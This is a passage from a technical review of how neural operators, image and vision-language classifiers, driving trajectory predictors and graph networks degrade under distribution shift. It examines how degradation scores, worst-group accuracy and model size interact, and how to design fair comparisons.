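Researchers handle tuning differently. That study used the settings each design's inventors recommend, and it warns that another dataset, grid or budget could change the ranking. *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows* (2025) gives every design small, medium and large presets without tuning them case by case. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) recommends reporting the best result after a reasonable and stated amount of tuning. This policy seems the fairest for comparing what designs can do, but it takes the most resources, and "reasonable" is open to interpretation.

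Training every architecture on the same data may still favour one of them. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) hypothesises that architectures are sensitive to different features of their input, so a single training set may cover one architecture's weaknesses and miss another's. The paper demonstrates its own method on only one architecture. Test data can have the same problem. In *ELADO*, Ehebrecht, Scharle and Atzmueller (2026) built an additional set of difficult problems by selecting cases according to the errors of one trained Fourier operator. They acknowledge that this biases the set towards problems that are difficult for that architecture.

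### Three designs and five equations

*Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, the opening section's example of a fixed list of stress tests, compares three architectures on five equations. It uses 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 750 trained models.

The Fourier neural operator (FNO) splits its input into waves of different frequencies, applies learned weights to the lowest ones and converts the result back. DeepONet uses one network to process the input function and another to process the coordinates where the solution is needed. The convolutional neural operator (CNO) applies small local filters, much as an image classifier does.

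The equations differ widely. Poisson's equation describes steady states, such as the final temperatures in a heated plate. The nonlinear Schrödinger equation describes waves, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids. Black–Scholes gives the price of a financial option from its eventual payoff, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation produces chaotic patterns.

Shikhman (2026), in *Forcing and Diagnosing Failure Modes of Fourier Neural Operators*, defines the degradation factor for the model trained with seed $i$ as

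$$D^{(i)} = \frac{E^{(i)}_{\text{stress}}}{E^{(i)}_{\text{base}}}$$

where $E_{\text{base}}$ is the error on clean test data and $E_{\text{stress}}$ is the largest error anywhere on a grid of related shifts, such as several values of one parameter. If a model has a clean error of 2% and errors of 2%, 3% and 8% on the grid, its factor is 4. The published figure is the mean factor over all seeds. It is therefore an average over training runs of the worst case within each run, an order of aggregation that keeps every run's worst result. Each kind of stress has its own factor, so it is not yet a worst case over everything tested.

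The table gives the mean factors, leaving out five tests in which every factor was between 0.91 and 1.06. The last two rows, calculated from the published factors, include those five tests.

| Equation and stress | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson: coefficients rescaled | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| Poisson: new boundary values | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Poisson: change of resolution | 18.42 | 1.88 | 1.05 |
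| Poisson: small input disturbances | 11.20 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| Schrödinger: stronger nonlinearity | 3.87 | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| Schrödinger: change of resolution | 1.02 | 0.99 | 2.20 |
| Schrödinger: longer prediction | 1.45 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| Navier–Stokes: change of resolution | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.56 |
| Navier–Stokes: longer prediction | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.14 |
| Black–Scholes: higher volatility | 2.07 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
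| Black–Scholes: new kind of payoff | 6.31 | 2.34 | 12.24 |
| Black–Scholes: change of resolution | 2.24 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky: longer prediction | 1.61 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| Average of all 18 tests | 3.39 | 1.38 | 2.01 |
| Largest of all 18 tests | 18.42 | 3.27 | 12.24 |

The FNO had the lowest clean error on all five equations. On Poisson it was also by far the least robust to input disturbances and changes of resolution. The CNO had a higher clean error on Poisson, but its error hardly rose under any of the four stresses.

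Over all 18 tests, both the average and the maximum rank DeepONet first, the CNO second and the FNO last. But the FNO is last only because of the four Poisson tests. Without them, it has an average of 1.99 and a maximum of 6.31, compared with 2.28 and 12.24 for the CNO. So the comparison doesn't support a general claim that convolutional designs degrade more gracefully than Fourier ones.

The CNO's factor varied widely between seeds, with a mean of 12.24 and a standard deviation of 7.8, but 50 runs are enough to put the true mean between about 10 and 14 with 95% confidence. A larger set of 200 FNOs per equation gave similar averages for most tests, such as 11.1 for disturbances on Poisson. New boundary values are an exception. In the text, Shikhman describes errors that rose more than tenfold in the most severe cases, but the 50 runs in the table have a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation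 of 0.19. With that mean and standard deviation, none of the 50 runs can exceed 3, so the two figures must come from different tests.

### Why accuracy and robustness can part ways

A design can have a very low clean error and still be fragile if it makes its large mistakes on features that are rare in clean data. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* makes this precise for a simple kind of Poisson solver, which multiplies each frequency component of its input, $f_i$, by a learned number $h(\lambda_i)$. The correct multiplier is $1/\lambda_i$, and the squared error (in a norm based on the solution's gradient) is exactly

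$$\sum_i \lambda_i\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_i} - h(\lambda_i)\right)^2 |f_i|^2$$

The part before $|f_i|^2$ depends only on the model and the equation, and $|f_i|^2$ depends only on the input. A shift towards higher frequencies leaves the model's mistakes unchanged but gives some of them more weight.

As a simplified example, suppose model X has an error of 1% on low frequencies and 40% on high ones, while model Y has 5% on both. If high frequencies make up 0.1% of the weight in clean data, X has the lower overall root-mean-square error, at 1.6% compared with Y's 5%. If they make up half the weight after a shift, Y's error stays at 5% but X's rises to 28%, a degradation factor of nearly 18.

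The paper compares three error measures for such a solver: the largest mismatch at any frequency, the average mismatch over all frequencies, and a mismatch weighted by the frequencies in the particular input. In its experiments, the weighted measure, multiplied by the size of the input, predicted the error consistently under four conditions. The other two could mislead because they ignore the input. The exact formula does not apply to the FNO, which is not a simple multiplier of frequencies, but the reweighting may still explain part of its behaviour.

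Shikhman also examined which spatial scales the error falls on when the resolution changes. On Navier–Stokes, refining the grid from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 points hardly changed the FNO's total error, but the added error was concentrated in fine detail that only the new grid could show. The network reproduced the large eddies and missed the small ones, which carry little of the flow's energy. The paper also gives a mathematical result for an idealised network that can output only frequencies up to a limit $N$. Its average squared error equals its error below $N$ plus all the energy the true solution has above $N$, and training can reduce only the error below $N$. A real FNO is less restricted, since each layer also contains a pointwise path and a nonlinear function, which can create higher frequencies.

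The Navier–Stokes result shows that a model can fail qualitatively even when its factor is near 1. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, by Sakarvadia and colleagues, reports a more general failure. In its tests, learned operators could not predict accurately at resolutions they had not trained on. One cause it identifies is aliasing, in which frequencies too high for a grid to represent appear as false lower ones.

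The option-pricing result has a different cause. The shifted payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold price, and the training data contained few payoffs of this kind. The Black–Scholes equation is linear, so the price of a combination of payoffs is the same combination of their prices. A network that had learned this property could have applied much of what it learned from smooth payoffs to this one. Shikhman concludes that the FNO instead learned a solver for the payoffs most common in its training data.

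### Errors over repeated predictions

Some neural operators predict one short step ahead, and users obtain a longer forecast by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Each step adds a new error and carries forward the old ones. Shikhman bounds the total error in terms of the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the one-step map, which is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two inputs.

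Let $e_n$ be the error after $n$ steps, and suppose the network's error in one step from a correct state is at most $\varepsilon$. At the next step, the network starts from a state that is off by $e_n$. Its step can stretch that distance to at most $Le_n$, and its own new mistake adds at most $\varepsilon$:

$$e_{n+1} \le L e_n + \varepsilon$$

Starting from $e_0 = 0$ and applying this repeatedly gives

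$$e_n \le \varepsilon\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}\right) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

for $L \ne 1$, and $e_n \le n\varepsilon$ for $L = 1$. The same bound holds if $L$ describes the true equation instead of the network, provided the one-step error stays below $\varepsilon$ on the states the network itself produces. That condition is harder to guarantee, since those states may be unlike anything in the training data.

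With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 73.4 |

If $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink and the total cannot exceed $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, which is 0.1 here. If $L$ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. After five steps the two cases are still close, so a short test may not distinguish them.

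This mechanism could make failure gradual or runaway, but it doesn't establish how the FNO, DeepONet or the CNO fail. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so with $L = 1.2$ the actual error may still stay small, for instance if the mistakes point in directions that the map shrinks. The architecture also doesn't determine $L$. Two trained models of the same design can have different constants, and one model can stretch some states and shrink others.

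We also can't tell from the measurements which case applies. In the 200-model tests, the FNO's Navier–Stokes error grew about 3.5-fold over roughly five times the training horizon, but even $L = 1$ permits a fivefold rise over five steps. The three designs also had almost the same factors on this test (3.30, 3.27 and 3.14), which suggests that the equation or the task mattered more than the architecture.

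A forecast can also be poor even when its degradation factor is modest. On the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the FNO's error rose only 1.6-fold over about twice the training horizon, but its forecasts settled into smoother, weaker oscillations than the real ones. Shikhman suggests that the network damps the chaos. This would keep the error from growing rapidly but would also remove the behaviour a user would want to simulate.

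### Tunnels, cavities and six designs

*Beyond Arbitrary Geometry* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a shift in the shape of the region on which a network solves an equation. Many recent operators accept any mesh, the set of points and edges that represents a shape, but they may not predict well on every shape. The study uses boxes with tunnels through them and closed cavities inside. Tilting a tunnel changes only the box's geometry, whereas adding a third tunnel to a box with two changes its topology, because no smooth deformation can turn one box into the other.

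The networks predict how a quantity diffuses through the box. There are three versions of the task: values at points, such as temperature; values along edges, such as circulation; and values through faces, such as magnetic flux. There are also four kinds of shift:

- In protocol A, the models train on upright tunnels and round cavities, and the test tilts and stretches them.
- Protocol B trains on up to two tunnels and tests on three.
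- Protocol C does the same with cavities.
- Protocol D trains on up to two of each and tests on three of each.

Chen and colleagues combined three versions with four shifts to make twelve tasks. On each task, they trained six designs of 1.1 to 1.2 million parameters for 300 epochs with three seeds, for a total of 216 runs. For each seed, they divided the error on 200 shifted shapes by the error on 200 familiar ones, then took the median of the three ratios. The median limits the effect of one odd run, but it can also hide a bad model that a user might deploy. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 5 have a median of 1.2 and a mean of 2.4.

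Five of the six designs have to infer tunnels and cavities from the mesh or its coordinates. The sixth, TNO, receives extra information about them, so a good result for TNO may be due to its input as much as its architecture.

New topology usually did more harm than new geometry. Chen and colleagues divided each design's ratios in protocols B to D by its ratio in protocol A. For the five designs without the extra information, the result was above 1 in 37 of 45 cases, with a geometric mean of 1.11. Adding a third tunnel also changes the mesh size and the mix of frequencies, so topology may not be the only cause.

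The next table summarises each design's results on the twelve tasks. The average and worst ratios come from the study's published ratios, and the other columns use its published median errors. An error of 0 is perfect, and a network that outputs zero everywhere scores 1.

| Design | Average ratio | Worst ratio | Average rise in error | Worst rise in error | Average error after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
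| GAOT | 1.05 | 1.33 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.547 |
| TNO | 1.08 | 1.50 | 0.007 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| RIGNO | 1.11 | 1.26 | 0.027 | 0.084 | 0.233 |
| Transolver | 1.15 | 1.41 | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.346 |
| MGN | 1.22 | 1.51 | 0.041 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| GNOT | 1.31 | 1.91 | 0.058 | 0.156 | 0.282 |

The best design depends on which ratio score is used. GAOT, which combines a graph network with a transformer, has the lowest average, and RIGNO, which passes messages between regions of the shape, has the lowest maximum. TNO is second on the average but fourth on the maximum. Four tasks lower its average because its error on them was smaller on the shifted shapes than on familiar ones. If those gains count as no change, its average rises to 1.13, behind RIGNO's. With only three seeds, differences of this size between neighbouring designs are uncertain, but GNOT is last on both scores by a wide margin.

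### Small clean errors and large ratios

GAOT's lead on the average ratio is misleading, because it has the highest error of the six designs on all twelve shifted tasks. Its ratios are low because its clean errors are high, as with the forecasting network GRU earlier. If the error rises by 0.05, the ratio is 6 for a clean error of 0.01 but only 1.1 for a clean error of 0.50.

A high clean error also limits how much the ratio can grow before the model does no better than a network that outputs zero everywhere. GAOT has a clean error of 0.848 on the face version of protocol A, so it would reach that point at a ratio of 1.18. MGN, with a clean error of 0.0091 on the point version of protocol B, would not reach it until the ratio was 110. Chen and colleagues warn that a low ratio alone is not enough evidence of robustness, and name GAOT as the example.

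The worst ratios show the opposite effect. Five of the six designs have their worst ratio on the same task, diffusion between points with a third tunnel, where their clean errors are all below 0.035. GNOT's error there rises from 0.018 to 0.035, a ratio of 1.91. GAOT's worst ratio is only 1.33, but its error rises from 0.517 to 0.686, ten times GNOT's increase. GAOT drops from second place to last when the designs are ranked by their largest rise in error.

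To check how much small denominators affect the ranking, we can leave out the four point tasks, where most of the clean errors are tiny. TNO then has the lowest average ratio, at 1.00, and GAOT is second with 1.08. RIGNO still has the lowest worst ratio and GNOT the highest. RIGNO also has the smallest worst rise in error, so its good worst-case result doesn't depend on whether we use ratios or differences, although GAOT's first place does depend on that choice.

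The error also has a denominator, because it divides the size of the mistake by the size of the true solution. Diffusion weakens rapidly varying inputs fastest, which leaves a small solution and makes even a small mistake a large relative error. This may partly explain why the input's average frequency was the most consistent predictor of error in the study, with a median rank correlation of 0.78.

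Tuning changes these denominators too. If tuning made a model's clean error 27 times smaller, as on the planetary task in The Well, and left its shifted error unchanged, its degradation factor would become 27 times larger. The tuned model would look far more fragile, even though its error was no higher on either clean or shifted data.

The same caution applies to the Poisson result in Shikhman's study. The FNO's clean error was below 1%, so even an 18-fold rise would leave it below about 18%. Going by the mean factors, the CNO had the lower error after the change of resolution unless its clean error was more than about 17.5 times the FNO's. For input disturbances, the threshold is about 10.6 times. The factors alone therefore show that the FNO's error grew proportionally more, but not that it ended up higher than the CNO's.

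On option pricing, the CNO had a higher clean error than the FNO and also a higher degradation factor when the payoff changed, so a small clean error in the denominator cannot explain its higher factor. Its average error after the shift was probably at least twice the FNO's.

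## Comparing models of different capacity

The comparisons of neural operators kept parameter counts similar to show the effect of architecture. To study the effect of size, researchers instead train one architecture at several sizes on the same data. Larger networks usually score better on clean data, but whether they also degrade less under a shift depends on which degradation score is used and how the networks were trained.

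### Average and worst-group error

Much of the evidence uses worst-group accuracy, where a group is a set of examples that share a label and one other attribute. In the Waterbirds dataset, a classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds in bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds are on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, because it holds in most of the training data even though the background does not make a bird a waterbird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

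Each group can serve as a shifted setting that contains only test examples from that group. If the clean score is the average accuracy over all groups in their usual proportions, the worst-case degradation score is that average minus the worst-group accuracy.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) increased model size well beyond the point where training error reaches zero. They trained the models on two image datasets with reweighting, which makes mistakes on rare groups count for more. As the models grew, average test error fell but worst-group error rose, so worst-case degradation increased.

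Their explanation is that large models can memorise the exceptions. Suppose a training set of 1,000 images has 950 in which bird and background match and 50 in which they don't. A classifier that relies on the background gets the 50 exceptions wrong, so to reach zero training error it has to memorise them, using details that occur in no other image. A classifier that relies on the bird itself might misread 10% of the birds and have to memorise 100 images. Training tends to find the solution that memorises fewer examples, so a large model ends up relying on the background. It makes no mistakes on the training images, but the memorised details don't help it classify a new waterbird on land.

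A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so reweighting works on it. If the 50 exceptions together count as much as the 950 typical images, relying on the background produces a weighted error of 50%, while relying on the bird produces 10%. A large model that already fits every training image has almost no loss left for reweighting to act on.

Sagawa and colleagues identified two properties of the data that matter, the proportions of the groups and the clarity of the spurious feature, and the example also shows why. If we discard 900 of the typical images, a background classifier still has to memorise 50 examples, but a bird classifier has to memorise only 10. In their experiments, subsampling the majority in this way reversed the trend, so that larger models had lower worst-group error. However, it leaves most of the training data unused.

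### Ordinary training

Reweighting requires the developer to know which group each training example belongs to. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied the more common case where the groups are unrecorded and training minimises the average loss. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT. They trained some networks from random weights and started others from weights pretrained on another dataset. They used Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, a dataset where a model judges how one sentence relates to another and words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction.

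Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these experiments. Networks trained from scratch had about the same worst-group error at every size. Pretrained networks improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the pretrained ResNet-152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than ResNet-18's.

The two studies are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group results at every size. Without reweighting, training does little to stop even a small model from relying on the background, so a small model has no worst-group advantage that a larger one could lose. Pham and colleagues' figures show how low worst-group performance was to begin with. The last column gives earlier results for group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group.

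| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 58.4% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 77.7% |

The finding that size "does not hurt" therefore applies to models that already fail badly on one group. The gains among pretrained networks are also hard to attribute to size alone, because a larger network may have learned more during pretraining.

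Later studies mostly found that larger models did no better on the worst group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared ResNets with 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. The larger ones were slightly more accurate overall but not consistently better for the disadvantaged group. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), enlarging standard classifiers did not help on Waterbirds or on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped, but enlarging the model further did not. The Waterbirds result matches Pham and colleagues' results for networks trained from scratch but not their results for pretrained ones.

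*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a theoretical study of ordinary training, proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss on familiar data. Relying on the feature can improve the clean score, so a developer who chooses a model size by that score alone may choose a model that relies more on the feature.

### Size in vision-language models

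Vision-language models learn from images paired with text and can classify pictures without training on the task. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, UrbanCars, models classify a car as an urban or a country type. Both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can be misleading.

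The rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet. The correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Within UrbanCars, the correlation with accuracy was 0.52 for pictures in which the background and the other object both matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models use context better, which helps only when the context is right.

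These correlations mix model size with training data and design, so the study also compares models that differ only in size, using all 26 pairs from 11 matched sets. On average, the larger model scored 2.63 points higher on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.56 points lower on CelebA and 4.22 points lower on UrbanCars.

The UrbanCars figure does not reliably describe any single family. The next table, calculated from the study's results, gives the average change in points from the smallest to the largest model in each set.

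| Model family | Matched sets | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4 | +3.9 | +0.9 | −6.6 |
| CLIPA | 2 | +2.9 | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| SigLIP | 2 | +4.1 | −1.9 | −17.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 3 | +3.9 | −0.9 | −20.8 |

All five sets from the two SigLIP families got worse on UrbanCars. Among the six CLIP and CLIPA sets, four improved, one did not change and one fell from 76.8% to 31.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. That fall outweighs the gains in the other three CLIP sets.

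Accuracy didn't rise steadily with model size either. In one CLIP set, four models of increasing size scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. Each size is represented by one released model, so we can't separate the effect of size from chance variation in training. The study also reports no average accuracy on UrbanCars, so its results give the worst group's accuracy but not how far it falls below a clean score.

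Training data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently than model size did. The correlation between the number of training images and UrbanCars worst-group accuracy was 0.41. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The study attributes this gap to filtering alone, but the two groups also had different mixes of model designs.

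Tests with corrupted images give similar results. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) found that larger video models were generally more accurate but did not consistently lose less accuracy under corruption. In *BRUCE*, the most robust models included one with 8 billion parameters and one with 72 billion.

### Driving predictors of five sizes

*ControlledShifts* compares models that predict where road users will go next. It reports average and worst-case results for each model, and the model size that does best on average differs from the one that does best in the worst case. The four main models are transformers: AutoBot with 1.5 million parameters, SceneTransformer with 7.6 million, Wayformer with 15.1 million and MTR with 27.2 million. A small baseline with about 0.6 million parameters receives only the past path of the vehicle it is predicting, without a map or any other road users.

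All the data come from about 45,000 scenarios in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For each shift, the researchers withheld one unusual part of the data for testing and used the rest for training and validation:

- The first shift withholds the 15% of scenarios with the most background agents, which are road users that don't affect the vehicle's behaviour, and then removes those agents from the test scenes.
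- The second withholds the 15% with the highest safety-relevance scores, where other road users are more likely to cross the vehicle's path.
- The third withholds distinctive road layouts, which turned out to be mostly long, straight corridors.

For each error measure, the study divides a reference model's error by the tested model's error, once on the validation data ("seen") and once on the withheld data ("unseen"). It combines the two ratios with a geometric mean and averages over five error measures:

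$$r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sqrt{\frac{e^{\text{ref}}_{j,\text{seen}}}{e_{j,\text{seen}}}\times\frac{e^{\text{ref}}_{j,\text{unseen}}}{e_{j,\text{unseen}}}}$$

A value above 1 means the tested model had smaller errors than the reference. For the quality score, the reference is the small baseline trained on the same split. For the stability score, it is the same design trained and tested on a random split, so a stability score of 1 means the shift made no difference overall.

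The table gives the average quality over the three shifts, then the stability under each shift. The last two columns are the mean and minimum of those three stability scores.

| Model | Parameters | Quality | Background agents | Safety | Road layouts | Mean stability | Minimum stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6M | 1.00 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 1.194 | 1.034 | 0.954 |
| AutoBot | 1.5M | 2.28 | 0.824 | 0.788 | 0.918 | 0.843 | 0.788 |
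| SceneTransformer | 7.6M | 1.76 | 0.915 | 1.016 | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.915 |
| Wayformer | 15.1M | 2.80 | 0.917 | 1.033 | 0.888 | 0.946 | 0.888 |
| MTR | 27.2M | 2.24 | 0.991 | 0.969 | 1.009 | 0.990 | 0.969 |

The quality and mean stability rankings are almost opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Wayformer and AutoBot come first and second on quality but fourth and fifth on mean stability. The smallest model has the highest mean stability, and the largest has the highest minimum stability.

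The baseline ranks first because of its road-layout score of 1.194. Its predicted end points were about 10.7 metres off on the random split but only 7.7 metres off on the withheld straight roads. Straight roads should be easier for a model without map input, so this gain reflects an easier test. If we cap stability at 1, MTR also has the best mean, at 0.987 against 0.969 for the baseline.

The stability score also differs from degradation as defined here because it compares each model with a separately trained one, and half of it is based on data like the training data. For example, Wayformer scored low on road layouts although its end-point error rose only 8% from seen to unseen roads. Its error on seen roads was already 18% higher than on the random split. The next table instead compares each trained model's end-point error on seen and unseen scenarios. This error is the distance from the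 true end point to the nearest of six predictions.

| Model | Average rise | Largest rise | Average error on unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.6% | 12.3% | 10.6 m |
| AutoBot | 28.4% | 36.6% | 3.4 m |
| SceneTransformer | 16.2% | 23.2% | 4.7 m |
| Wayformer | 13.6% | 21.3% | 2.7 m |
| MTR | 13.2% | 21.3% | 3.6 m |

Among the four transformers, the average rise now gets smaller with every increase in size. The largest rise follows the same order, with Wayformer and MTR almost tied. The baseline is best on both scores but has by far the largest error, like model C in the five-setting example. Its design also makes it insensitive to some shifts. It never receives other road users as input, so removing them cannot affect it, and its 12.3% rise in that test must come from differences in the scenarios themselves.

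The models rank differently on a safety measure. AutoBot had the lowest rate of predicted paths that came within 0.25 metres of another road user's true path under all three shifts. Its rate rose by 45% under the safety shift, but only to 3.2%, compared with 7.0% for MTR.

These comparisons don't isolate capacity, because each larger model also has a different design. The researchers shrank MTR from 60 million parameters because they had limited computing power, so the results may not show that design at its best. They also trained each model once per split. The paper takes this to mean that the shift explains all the differences, but stability compares two separate runs, which can differ by chance even when the design is the same.

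### Graph networks under an extreme shift

In *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two graph neural networks, each in two sizes. These models predict a value for each point in a network of linked points. They generated graphs with 500 points for training and 200 for testing. Each point had six features, and its target value was a fixed linear combination of them plus a little noise. In the shifted test data, the features moved by about five standard deviations and their spread changed.

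The table gives mean squared errors averaged over ten seeds. The last column gives the percentage drop in the correlation between predictions and true values.

| Network | Parameters | Clean error | Shifted error | Ratio | Loss of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, small | 1,000 | 2.77 | 691 | 249 | 78% |
| GCN, large | 66,000 | 3.45 | 457 | 133 | 89% |
| GAT, small | 5,000 | 2.54 | 805 | 316 | 73% |
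| GAT, large | 530,000 | 3.42 | 165 | 48 | 74% |

Yan and colleagues cite the 48-fold rise in the large GAT's error as evidence that capacity does not protect against a severe shift. All four networks did collapse, which supports this claim, but the errors of the two large networks rose by smaller factors than those of the small ones and ended lower. Measured by correlation, however, the large networks did slightly worse under the shift. The paper also describes the large GAT as exceptionally good on familiar data, although its clean error was higher than the small GAT's.

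The differences in error are also uncertain because results varied widely between seeds. The small GAT's error under shift had a standard deviation of 904, larger than its mean. The gap between the two GATs is about 2.2 times its standard error, and the gap between the two GCNs is smaller than its standard error.

The variants differed in more than size. The large networks had four layers instead of two. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Any of these differences could have changed how the error grew. The data also suit a very small model of the right form. Since the linear rule stays the same under the shift, an ordinary linear regression on the six features would have learned it from the training data and kept nearly all its accuracy.

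### A square-root law for tolerable shift

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, proved a bound under which capacity makes a model more robust. It concerns in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Their model is a transformer with one layer of linear attention and none of the other components of a real language model. Its tasks are linear regressions whose coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution, and the shift moves that distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho$. The worst error over all such shifts satisfies

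$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{clean error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of input features, $N$ is the number of examples in the input, and $m$ is the dimension of each attention head, which is one of the model's parallel attention units. The paper uses $m$ as its measure of capacity. If a user permits the error to rise by $\epsilon$ and the first penalty is the only one that matters, the largest tolerable shift is

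$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\epsilon}{C_1}\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

Doubling the tolerable shift then takes heads four times as large.

Larger heads can't reduce the second penalty because it does not depend on $m$. If we ignore the last term and use invented values of $C_1\sqrt{d} = 8$, $C_2 = 0.5$, $N = 25$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound guarantees a tolerable shift of 0.49 for $m = 16$, 0.92 for $m = 64$, 1.53 for $m = 256$ and 2.15 for $m = 1{,}024$. The guaranteed shift never exceeds 3.16, however large $m$ becomes. The square-root law therefore describes the bound only while the first penalty dominates.

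The theorem's dependence on capacity also rests on the assumption that larger heads make the loss less sensitive to changes in the task, with sensitivity proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$.

In simulations with five head sizes from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as $m^{0.453}$, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by giving them examples with some labels flipped. A model's limit was the largest flipped fraction at which its accuracy stayed above 70%. Clean accuracy correlated with this limit at 0.90, but the fixed threshold partly produces that correlation, because a model that scores below 70% without any flipped labels fails from the start. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly more flipped labels than the 7-billion-parameter model. A model can also resist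 flipped labels by ignoring the examples and relying on what it learned in training, which is not the ability the theorem describes.

### How to isolate the effect of capacity

A clean test of capacity uses one design trained at several sizes, with only one dimension changed at a time, such as layer width. The sizes should include some that can fit every training example and some that can't, because Sagawa and colleagues' mechanism depends on that difference. The data, preprocessing and shifted settings should be the same for every size, as should the pretraining data if the models are pretrained.

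Larger and smaller networks may need different amounts of training to reach the same stage, so an evaluator should treat training time as carefully as size. As in comparisons of architectures, the evaluator should also tune each size with the same effort and choose the settings without looking at the shifted results. The evaluator should then repeat the whole comparison with each training method of interest, because the method can change the outcome. Sagawa and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion under ordinary training, and in the brittleness study a larger network did much better than a small one with standard training but much worse with Mixup.

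Models of each size also need to be trained with several seeds. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) trained image classifiers repeatedly on CIFAR-10 and recorded how much their clean accuracy varied. A vision transformer with 22 million parameters averaged 78.16%, and one with 86 million averaged 78.64%. The 0.48-point gap is smaller than the range between the best and worst runs of either model (1.31 and 2.04 points), so one run of each could easily have put the smaller model ahead. The spread didn't change steadily with size. Among three ResNets, the middle one had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, while the smallest had 0.22 and the largest 0.17. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the spread at one size and assume it applies to the others.

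In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) ran a carefully controlled comparison of five sizes of BERT. They pretrained each size with ten seeds, then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on each task, which gave 50 models per size and task. They could then measure how often each size answered a particular example correctly. Single models would not have been enough for this, because two fine-tuning runs of the same size disagreed on about 8% of examples.

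On 4.2% of MultiNLI examples, the largest models were correct at least 40 percentage points less often than the smallest. To estimate how many of these cases were due to chance, Zhong and colleagues formed two groups, each containing half the small models and half the large ones. Differences between these groups could only be noise, and they reached 40 points on 0.35% of examples. Subtracting this from 4.2% shows that the largest models were truly worse on at least 3.9% of examples, even though their overall accuracy was about 10 points higher. Some of those examples had wrong or debatable labels, but most did not.

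An evaluator can use a permutation test to compare degradation scores across model sizes. The evaluator calculates the average and worst-case scores for every seed at every size, then shuffles the size labels among the runs to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

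## Shifts that occur naturally

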